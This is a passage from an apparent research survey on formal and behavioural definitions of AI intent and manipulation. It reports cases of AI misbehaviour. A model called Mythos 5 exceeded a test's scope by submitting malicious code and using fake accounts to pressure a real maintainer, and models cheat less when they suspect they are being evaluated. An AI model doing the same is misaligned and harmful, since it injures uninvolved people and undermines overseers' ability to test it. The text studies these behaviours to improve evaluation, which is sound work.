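Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the variables an agent intends to affect. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility given its own beliefs. An agent that takes action *a* intends to affect the variables O if there is a set O′, containing O and possibly other variables, such that

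$$E_a[U] \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} E_{a'}[U_{O'_a}]$$

and no smaller subset of O′ satisfies the same inequality. The left side is the utility the agent expects from *a*. On the right, the agent takes an alternative *a′*, but the variables in O′ keep the values that *a* would have given them. REF(*a*) is the *reference set*, which lists the alternatives the analyst compares with *a*.

In one example, a man chooses between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. Working either job subtracts 1. He takes the first job, for a total of 7.

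If the alternative to the first job is not working, which is worth 0, he intends both to get the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth 5 if he got the money anyway and 3 if she were impressed anyway, and in either case he would still take the job. Staying at home beats the job only when both are guaranteed, which makes it worth 8. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, because the second job would be worth 9 if she were impressed anyway, and he would choose it instead. Both jobs pay the same, so the pay can't explain why he chose one over the other.

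Requiring O′ to be as small as possible excludes incidental effects. Without this requirement, the man would also count as intending his new commute, because guaranteeing the pay, the admiration and the commute together would still make staying at home attractive.

Putting every alternative into the reference set can hide part of an agent's reasons. Suppose a philanthropist can support 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 after costs. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch, but he wouldn't switch if the 4 clinics were guaranteed. The definition then implies that he intends to help schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the definition implies that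 he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore leave the choice of reference set to the analyst. They suggest using the default of doing nothing, what everyone expected the agent to do, or what society regards as the moral choice, and accept that people may disagree about which is appropriate.

Intending to affect a variable is not the same as intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a definition for particular outcomes. An agent intends to *bring about* the value *o* of a variable O if

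- it intends to affect O,
- it considers *o* a possible result of its action, and
- no other value of O that it considers possible would give it higher expected utility.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in this definition, and both appear in a variant of the recommender. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, whatever it shows them, and the system earns more from this than from ordinary watching. The definition then implies that the system intends users to fall asleep, because it intends to affect their response and falling asleep is the possible response that is best for it. Yet the system has no influence over whether they fall asleep. The definition also implies that the system does not intend anyone to watch, because watching is only second best, even though the system chose its policy to get users to watch.

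Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated the second problem. They observe that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, but does not intend, to win the top prize, and suggest that it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes as intended. The system would then count as intending ordinary watching, but it would still count as intending users to fall asleep.

### Outcomes in particular settings

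Ward and colleagues repair the definition by attaching intentions to outcomes in particular settings of the background factors. Suppose an agent follows policy π. Their definition works as follows:

1. *Choose a reference policy.* REF(π) contains policies the agent could have followed instead. Take one of them, $\hat{\pi}$.
2. *Choose what to guarantee.* Pick a set of variables Y that includes the one in question, and for each of them a set of settings. W stands for all these choices of settings together.
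3. *Fix those outcomes.* In its chosen settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. In all other settings it follows its usual function. Ward and colleagues call this a *contextual intervention*.
4. *Compare the utilities.* Check whether
$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$
The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the reference policy with the chosen outcomes guaranteed.
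5. *Check that nothing is superfluous.* If the inequality would still hold with fewer variables or fewer settings, the choice in step 2 does not count.

The agent *intentionally causes* an outcome in setting *e* if some choice that passes steps 4 and 5 includes the outcome's variable and fixes it in *e*.

Suppose a robot surgeon's operation saves one patient in five, and all of them would die without it. If survival were guaranteed in the settings where the operation works, not operating would be just as good for the robot, so the robot intends those patients to survive. Guaranteeing the deaths in the other settings contributes nothing, so step 5 excludes those settings. The definition gives the right answer without requiring an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Step 5 also excludes the settings where users fall asleep, because they would do so under any policy and fixing their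 response changes nothing.

### What the recommender intends

In the running example, the test determines when the system intends the user to watch. First suppose that the system shows everyone addictive content and the reference policy shows everyone comedy. The addictive policy earns 1.0, and for the comedy policy to match it, the user has to watch in all four settings. Comedy lovers in a receptive mood would watch the comedy anyway, so watching has to be fixed only in the other three settings, whose probabilities add up to 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.55.

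If the system matches shows to people's preferences, it earns 0.9. The comedy policy earns 0.45, and guaranteeing that receptive drama lovers watch adds the missing 0.45. The addictive policy earns 0.1 more than the matching policy, entirely from users in an unreceptive mood, who would watch addictive content but refuse a matching show.

| Policy the system follows | Reference policy | Users whom the system intends to watch | Probability |
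|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content for everyone | Comedy for everyone | All except receptive comedy lovers | 55% |
| Matching content for everyone | Comedy for everyone | Receptive drama lovers | 45% |
| Addictive content for everyone | Matching content for everyone | Unreceptive users of either taste | 10% |
| Matching content for everyone | Addictive content for everyone | None | 0% |

The system therefore intends to influence the user under both policies, so this test, like the incentive test, is positive for useful service as well as manipulation.

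The 10% in the third row is probably closest to what people object to, since these users would otherwise have stopped watching. But it appears only if the analyst chooses the matching policy as the reference, and that choice requires the same outside judgement as restricting the incentive test to matching content. Larger reference sets remove the contrast. If the set contains all eight other policies and the analyst applies the test to each in turn, the system intends every viewing its policy produces, which is 100% of settings under the addictive policy and 90% under the matching one.

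In the last row, the addictive policy already earns more than the matching one, so the inequality holds without guaranteeing anything, and step 5 excludes everything else. An agent therefore has no intentions relative to a better policy. This makes it important to apply minimality separately for each reference policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula takes the best alternative in the whole set. If the set contained both the comedy policy and the addictive policy, their formula would imply that a recommender that showed people what they like did not intend to affect anyone's viewing. If each comparison is made separately, the one with comedy still yields the 45%. Likewise, the comparison with doing nothing shows that the philanthropist does intend to support the clinics. Ward and colleagues' inequality uses one alternative policy at a time, which supports the separate reading.

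Even when the comparison is with matching content, the test doesn't detect whether a user watched out of interest or compulsion, because H has the same value in both cases. It detects only whether the system needed the addictive content to get its views. In the original version of the example, where the addictive and matching policies both earn 1.0, a system that shows everyone addictive content doesn't intend anyone to watch relative to the matching policy, because all users would have watched anyway.

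### The agent's own model

Ward and colleagues assess an agent's intentions using the SCIM that represents its beliefs. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in this subjective model. In Halpern's definition, an event is roughly an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, if necessary with some other facts held as they were. Holding facts fixed is needed when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Her throw still counts as the cause, because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy had stayed still, as he actually did.

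The proof depends on minimality. If the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the reference policy, guaranteeing it there changes nothing, so step 5 excludes that setting. Every intended outcome is therefore one that the reference policy would have changed, so an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes will be the same whatever it does.

Whether an influence is intended depends on the agent's model, which may be wrong. In a long-discussed example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted this death and caused it, but he did not intend it, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. Conversely, a recommender could intend an influence that it does not have, for example if it chose red thumbnails because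 its model wrongly implied that they make users trust it.

Ward and colleagues also prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion: a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. An analyst can therefore use one diagram to rule out both if it matches both the world and the agent's beliefs. In the thumbnail case, a correct diagram would have no path through trust, which rules out the incentive but not the intention.

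Many systems have no explicit model for an analyst to inspect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict the actions' effects. It starts from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with intent if they want a result, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. An agent's reward can stand in for the desire, and training makes actions that bring about the rewarded result more frequent. The paper leaves more doubt about whether a system without a model can have beliefs.

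*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, assesses intent by a system's design, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This test is easier to apply when a system's beliefs are obscure, but it would miss a learned strategy that the designers never foresaw, the kind of manipulation that most concerns Carroll and colleagues. Ward and colleagues themselves infer intentions from how a system's behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed.

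### When the outcome is another agent's decision

In the running example the user is a fixed function, but the definition also applies when the outcome is a decision by someone with their own goals. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a signalling game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses whether to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

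In the equilibrium they study, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only a defender that retreats. Neither could do better by changing its policy alone. Because most defenders are strong, the attacker is right not to attack one that defends, and a weak defender benefits from being mistaken for a strong one.

Let the reference policy be the honest one, under which a weak defender retreats:

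| | Strong (90%) | Weak (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest policy | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest policy, with no attack on the weak defender guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the attacker is guaranteed not to attack, the defender does better by being honest than by bluffing. The defender therefore intends the attacker's decision not to attack, as Sahbane and colleagues conclude. By the minimality condition, it intends this only when it is weak. A strong defender defends under either policy and the attacker does not attack, so that decision does not need to be guaranteed in that setting.

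The calculation keeps the attacker's rule fixed while the defender's policy changes. This doesn't affect the result here, because attacking only those who retreat is also the best response to an honest defender. In other games, the analyst would have to decide whether to recalculate the other agent's response before making the comparison.

A reference policy is easier to choose here than for the recommender. The defender has a fact to report, so one of its policies is recognizably honest. The recommender only chooses between comedy, drama and addictive content, and the example has no equally obvious standard for what it should show.

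### Foreseen side effects

Lawyers have argued about intention for much longer than computer scientists have. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, derives twelve requirements for a definition from the criminal law, mainly that of the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of them are fairly basic. The agent must be at least potentially aware of the result, be free to act otherwise, and actually do something rather than merely wish. Its actions must be what causes the result, and the intention must exist at the time of the act. Ward and colleagues discuss the other seven, and by their account their definition meets all but the last:

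| Requirement | How the definition treats it |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees the result as an effect of its action | The decision must cause the outcome in the agent's model |
| The result need not be likely | Any setting with a nonzero probability can count |
| What matters is the agent's own judgement of causes and risks | The model represents the agent's beliefs |
| Intention does not depend on success | The verdict depends on the agent's model, not on what really happens |
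| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Guaranteeing the means also brings about the end |
| Future results require a commitment to act | The agent chooses a whole policy, which settles its later actions |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | The definition leaves them out |

The fourth row needs a qualification, because the definition counts watching as intended only in settings where the policy works. Suppose the matching policy shows a drama to a drama lover in an unreceptive mood, who doesn't watch. The system was trying to get a view, but under the definition it did not intend to cause watching in that setting, since no watching occurred. An analyst who wants to catch failed attempts at manipulation should therefore examine all the settings the agent considers possible, not just the one at hand.

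The fifth row reflects a rule that courts apply strictly. In a British case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The counterfactual definitions generally agree that such means are intended, but they can fail to count an end as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, at a cost of 1, for good grades worth 10, which lead to a job worth another 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study, because she would get 19 by studying and 10 otherwise. Under the definition, she therefore intends the grades but not the job. The job does count as intended if the model includes a variable for her sense of accomplishment and attaches the value of the grades to that variable. Ward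 and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so the same problem could arise with a recommender that values both a user's trust and the purchases that follow from it.

#### Direct and indirect intent

The seventh requirement is disputed. Lawyers distinguish *direct intent*, where the agent aims at a result, from *indirect* or *oblique intent*, where the result is an almost certain side effect of something the agent aims at. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) tests Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on a standard legal example. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will die. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value *k*.

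Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. If the payout were guaranteed without it, going shopping would be worth 101, so the owner intends the payout. Guaranteeing the explosion would also bring the payout, so the owner intends the explosion too. But guaranteeing only the deaths would bring no payout, and shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, so by this definition the owner does not intend to kill anyone. In England and Wales, a jury could still find the intention needed for murder if death was virtually certain and the owner knew it.

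To address this, Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent that directly intends some result also obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds a threshold *C*, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers actions that are unlikely to succeed. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the owner's plan succeeds. The definition does not use the agent's utility function, so an analyst needs the agent's predictions but not a full account of its goals. However, it also includes trivial effects, and Ashton acknowledges that it implies the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping.

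A definition based on probability can erase the distinction. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an agent as showing evidence of intention towards a set of states if its policy makes those states most likely among the policies compared. If the only alternative is shopping, planting the bomb maximizes the chance that the passengers die, so it counts as evidence of an intention to kill them. This definition also depends on the comparison set. A recommender that shows matching content shows evidence of intending people to watch only if the analyst leaves out policies that show addictive content and get more views.

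Direct intent may be worth keeping separate, since people often judge means and side effects differently. Most think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. They are less comfortable if the track loops back towards the five, so that only hitting the one person stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition reflects part of this difference, but its result in the loop case depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. The agent intends the death if being hit and dying are one variable, but only the collision if they are separate. Similarly, if anxious users click more, a modeller could represent "anxious" and "distressed" as one variable or two. With two variables, where only anxiety affects clicks, the system would intend the anxiety but not the distress.

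Leaving out side effects matters a lot for manipulation, because a system can knowingly change people and still pass both tests if the change doesn't affect its utility. Suppose addictive videos also make people more hostile to strangers, and the recommender predicts this for every user, but hostility has no effect on views. The system does not intend the hostility, because it would have no reason to show different videos if the hostility were guaranteed anyway. It also has no incentive to cause the hostility, because no path leads from hostility to its utility.

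Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate, but only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. This would apply to a recommender that does not distinguish between holding its viewers through interest and holding them through compulsion. It applies less clearly to the hostility, which plays no part in getting anyone to watch.

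Under Ashton's threshold, the hostility would count as obliquely intended if it were nearly certain. If it were merely possible, whether it counted would depend on how the analyst described the outcome. Ashton points out that automation can turn a tiny risk per decision into a high chance of at least one bad result. If a recommender has a thousand users and a 0.5% chance of making each one hostile, it has a 99.3% chance of making at least one hostile, assuming the cases are independent. At a threshold of 95%, making someone hostile counts as obliquely intended, but making any particular user hostile does not.

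## Inferring intent from a system's behaviour

Applying the subjective definition of intention requires the system's own causal model and its utility, which nobody can simply read out of a large neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a second definition that relies only on behaviour. The evaluator guarantees the outcome the system may have been aiming at, runs the system again and checks whether its policy changes. If a recommender stops showing addictive content once people are certain to watch anyway, getting them to watch was a reason for showing it.

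### The behavioural definition

The definition uses a *policy oracle*, written Γ. This is a function that gives the policy the system would adopt under each possible intervention on its environment. In the ordinary environment M, the system follows the policy π = Γ(M). It *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome in setting *e* if there is a set of variables Y that includes the outcome's variable, and a choice of settings W that includes *e* for that variable, such that

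$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would change the policy. On the right is the environment after the same contextual intervention as in the subjective definition. Here the evaluator compares policies instead of utilities, so they don't need to know what the system is trying to maximize. M also represents the real environment, not the system's beliefs about it.

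How the evaluator reruns the system depends on the kind of system. If a recommender no longer learns, the evaluator has to retrain it with the outcome guaranteed. A language model can respond to a changed prompt without retraining. This takes much less work, but the evaluator is then only stating in the prompt that the outcome is guaranteed, and the model may not behave as if that were true.

The definition applies to many systems. For example, a thermostat stops heating if something else keeps the room warm, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, but consider the definition more appropriate for systems that better fit the description of a rational agent.

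### When the two definitions agree

They prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions:

- The system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy has the highest possible expected utility under every intervention.
- It follows π instead of an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ only if π earns strictly more.

To prove one direction, suppose that fixing the outcomes makes the system switch from π to $\hat{\pi}$. Fixing them doesn't affect what π earns, because they have the values π would have produced. Since the system is still optimal, $\hat{\pi}$ must now earn at least as much as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. For the other direction, suppose that inequality holds. If $\hat{\pi}$ now earns more than π, an optimal system has to change its policy. If they earn the same, the second condition makes it change.

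The second condition matters in the recommender example, where the best policy can only tie with another. Suppose the system shows everyone addictive content and the evaluator guarantees that everyone watches. All nine policies then earn 1.0. A system that kept showing addictive content would still be optimal, so the test would find no intention, even though the policy's only benefit was views. An evaluator could break the tie by deducting 0.01 each time the system shows addictive content. In ordinary conditions, addictive content for everyone would still be the best policy, at 0.99. With viewing guaranteed, any policy without addictive content would earn 1.0, so an optimal system would have to switch.

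The behavioural definition replaces the reference set with the options the system has during the test, from which the system itself chooses the alternative. If all nine policies are available, guaranteeing that users in an unreceptive mood watch is enough to make the system switch to matching content, so it intends the same 10% of viewings as when matching content is the reference policy. If its only other option is comedy for everyone, it intends the same 55% as when comedy is the reference. The evaluator therefore still has to judge what to compare the system with, by deciding which options to make available.

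### The CoinRun agents

Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left of the level and the coin is normally at the far right, so an agent that aims for the coin behaves just like one that aims for the end of the level.

The experimenters separated getting the coin from reaching the end of the level by moving the coin directly in front of the agent. An agent trained on ordinary levels still went to the end. Its policy did not change when the coin was guaranteed, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for that policy. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

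The test on the first agent does not rule out that the coin was one reason among several. The man who took a job for the pay and to impress his girlfriend would still take it if only one of these were guaranteed. A complete test would cover every combination of outcomes. There are $2^n - 1$ combinations for *n* outcomes, or 1,023 for ten. Ward and colleagues concede that checking them all is infeasible.

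### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They treated the prompt as the environment and counted a response with a different meaning as a change of policy.

In one scenario, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its original response to get the user to seek medical help.

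In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user wanted ideas for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it just agreed. If the user had suggested an apple, it called this a good choice and went on hinting. The apple version is a useful control because it is almost identical to the banana version, so the hints didn't stop merely because there was an extra sentence about fruit.

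They also tested an instrumental step by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". By the behavioural definition, it intended the user to say both words. But the prompt practically spelled out this plan, so the result shows that the test can detect an intermediate aim, but not that GPT-4 would have formed one unprompted.

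#### A doubtful verdict

The last demonstration is harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. The policy changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the definition GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence mentioned C-4. In that case, it did not intend the result, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test is wrong. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. Teaching the user to make it may then have been intentional, and the test may be right.

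On both readings, GPT-4 reacted to the mention of C-4, not to the user's existing knowledge. An evaluator could check this with a prompt in which the user mentions C-4 but says they have never made it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the change would not be evidence that it intended to inform anyone. The check would not show which reading was correct, because both predict a refusal.

For each demonstration, Ward and colleagues report a single exchange with each version of the prompt. They did not measure how often the test is wrong, which would require systems whose intentions are known by some other means.

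### What ordinary behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that it is often impossible to predict from existing records what a system would do if an outcome were guaranteed, even if the system is competent and the records are complete. They assume that the system chooses the best decision according to its own causal model and that it is *grounded*, meaning that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where observers have watched the system.

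Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the five have good blood pressure. The AI is then deployed to patients who take another drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Two different causal models fit everything observed so far:

| Causal model | A succeeds, ordinary patients | B succeeds, ordinary patients | A succeeds, with the drug | B succeeds, with the drug |
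|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would keep choosing B, and an AI with the second would switch to A. The records can't show which model the AI has, because they don't include anyone from the other three types with good blood pressure. They show only that the AI believes B's success rate with the drug is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's.

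Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such records rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where a decision either succeeds or fails and the system observes nothing before choosing, an observer can rule out a decision *d\** under a new condition *z* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) + P_{d^*}(z, \text{failure}) > 1$$

Both probabilities come from the old records. If *z* occurred less than half the time under every decision, the sum can't exceed 1, and the observer can't rule anything out. In the example, good blood pressure occurred 40% of the time, so the sum is at most 0.8.

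An evaluator therefore usually has to run the system with the outcome guaranteed, especially if the outcome is rare. Ward and colleagues cite a proof that a system which performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of interventions must have an approximately correct causal model, but observers rarely see a system under so many interventions. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are harmful, which makes it difficult to establish whether the system foresaw a side effect.

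### Replaying an attempt at manipulation

In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 put pressure on a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had given it internet access, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code.

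Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack depended on this belief. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

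After about four such edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the model stopped in only 5% of Anthropic's own replays with added evidence that the targets were real.

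If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue the task. In one case, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the evidence doesn't show whether this reasoning caused the attack or only justified it.

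The replays changed facts about the maintainer but did not guarantee any outcome, so they don't test intent as Ward and colleagues define it. To test it, an evaluator could edit the summary to say that the maintainer had already accepted the code, and see whether the model still created fake accounts. If it didn't, that would be evidence that it intended to influence the maintainer's decision. Another version could say that the model already had the protected data. If the model stopped pressuring the maintainer in that version too, the maintainer's approval was probably only a means of getting the data.

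The gap between answers and actions also limits what evaluators can learn by asking a model about its intentions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and only three of the models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

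### When the system suspects a test

A change in behaviour is evidence of intent only if the guaranteed outcome caused it. A system that suspects it is being tested may instead change its behaviour because of the test, which can produce errors in both directions:

- *False evidence of intent.* A sentence announcing that the maintainer has already approved the code may look planted. If it makes the model suspect a test of its conduct, the model may stop creating fake accounts for that reason.
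- *Missed intent.* If the model already suspects a test in the original scenario, it may behave well in both versions. The evaluator then sees no change, although the model would have pressured a maintainer in ordinary use.

There is direct evidence that suspicion can have such effects. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning into runs that had lacked it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these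 results very tentative, and they come from one artificial environment. Still, if a line that offers no guarantee can remove most of the behaviour, the same drop after a guarantee is weak evidence of intent.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility does not necessarily affect what a model does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By this measure, the figures were 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to the company's own report, cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).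 As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2%. Later Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were much more likely to suspect such a test. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment.

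A model can also believe that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that its conduct is being tested. This could make it behave worse, because it may assume that nobody will get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays.

### Running the test

Wording also needs a control. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model while it was choosing moves on a grid and added a neutral sentence, which recommended no move, to its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that a model can also produce substantially different responses to the same prompt. A single pair of responses, as in the GPT-4 demonstrations, can't distinguish this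 variation from an effect of the guarantee.

An evaluator could test whether a model intends to influence a maintainer's decision as follows:

1. *Choose the outcome and the behaviour.* The outcome is that the maintainer accepts the code, and the behaviour is the creation of fake accounts. Decide in advance what counts as a change.
2. *Run the original scenario many times.* If the model rarely creates fake accounts, there is too little behaviour for the guarantee to change.
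3. *Guarantee the outcome.* Add that the maintainer has already accepted the code, using several different wordings, and leave everything else the same. Add it early, because a model may be harder to redirect once it has settled on a plan. In the grid experiment, a sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed its preference if its confidence was below 70%, but did so only 62.5% of the time if its confidence was 95% or more.
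4. *Control for wording.* In a separate set of runs, add a similar sentence that doesn't guarantee the outcome, for example that the maintainer has accepted someone else's code. This plays the same role as the apple in the banana game, and would also show whether the topic alone causes the change, as it may have done with C-4.
5. *Control for suspicion.* Run the original and the guaranteed versions again with a line stating that this is a test. If the line alone removes most of the fake accounts, suspicion could explain the effect of the guarantee. Sorting the runs afterwards by whether the model mentioned a test is less reliable, since the guarantee may itself have caused the suspicion, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.
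6. *Check that the model accepts the guarantee.* Ask a separate copy whether the maintainer has accepted the code. A "no" means that the guarantee failed. A "yes" is weaker evidence, because Mythos 5 gave correct answers about the maintainer and then acted as if they were false.
7. *Test combinations.* If nothing changes, guarantee other plausible outcomes too, both separately and together, in case the model has more than one reason for what it does.

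Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator runs each version 100 times. The model creates fake accounts in 60 runs of the original version, 15 with the guarantee, 56 with the similar sentence and 50 with the line about a test. With this many runs, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points, so neither control shows a clear effect. The guarantee lowers the rate by 45 points, which is good evidence that the model intended to get the code accepted. If the line about a test had lowered the rate to 18%, the evaluator could not tell whether the guarantee worked because the model no longer needed the maintainer's approval or because the model suspected a test.

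## Separating manipulation from persuasion

A doctor who explains why a patient should take a medicine intends to change the patient's decision. If the patient were certain to take it anyway, the doctor could skip the explanation. Teachers and honest advisers intend to influence people in the same way, so a definition of manipulation must require more than intended influence.

Carroll and colleagues find that possible definitions depend on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways in which a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Requiring any of these features excludes some innocent influence, but also some cases that look like manipulation:

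| Required feature | Innocent influence it excludes | What it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Effects that earn the system nothing | A language model that imitates manipulative text without any reward for it |
| Intent | Accidents | Reckless influence, and side effects that the system foresees |
| Covertness | Open argument and advice | Nagging, guilt trips and other open pressure |
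| Harm | Harmless tricks, such as a surprise party | Tricking someone for their own good |

Carroll and colleagues use the first three to define manipulation. They count a system as manipulative when it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts their definition but notes that some researchers think a person can know they are being manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice.

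One good reason to leave harm out of the definition is that manipulation can benefit its target. Robert Noggle discusses an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She benefits, yet it still seems that the friend should have used another method if one was available. Including harm would also require a baseline to measure it against.

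### Hidden influence

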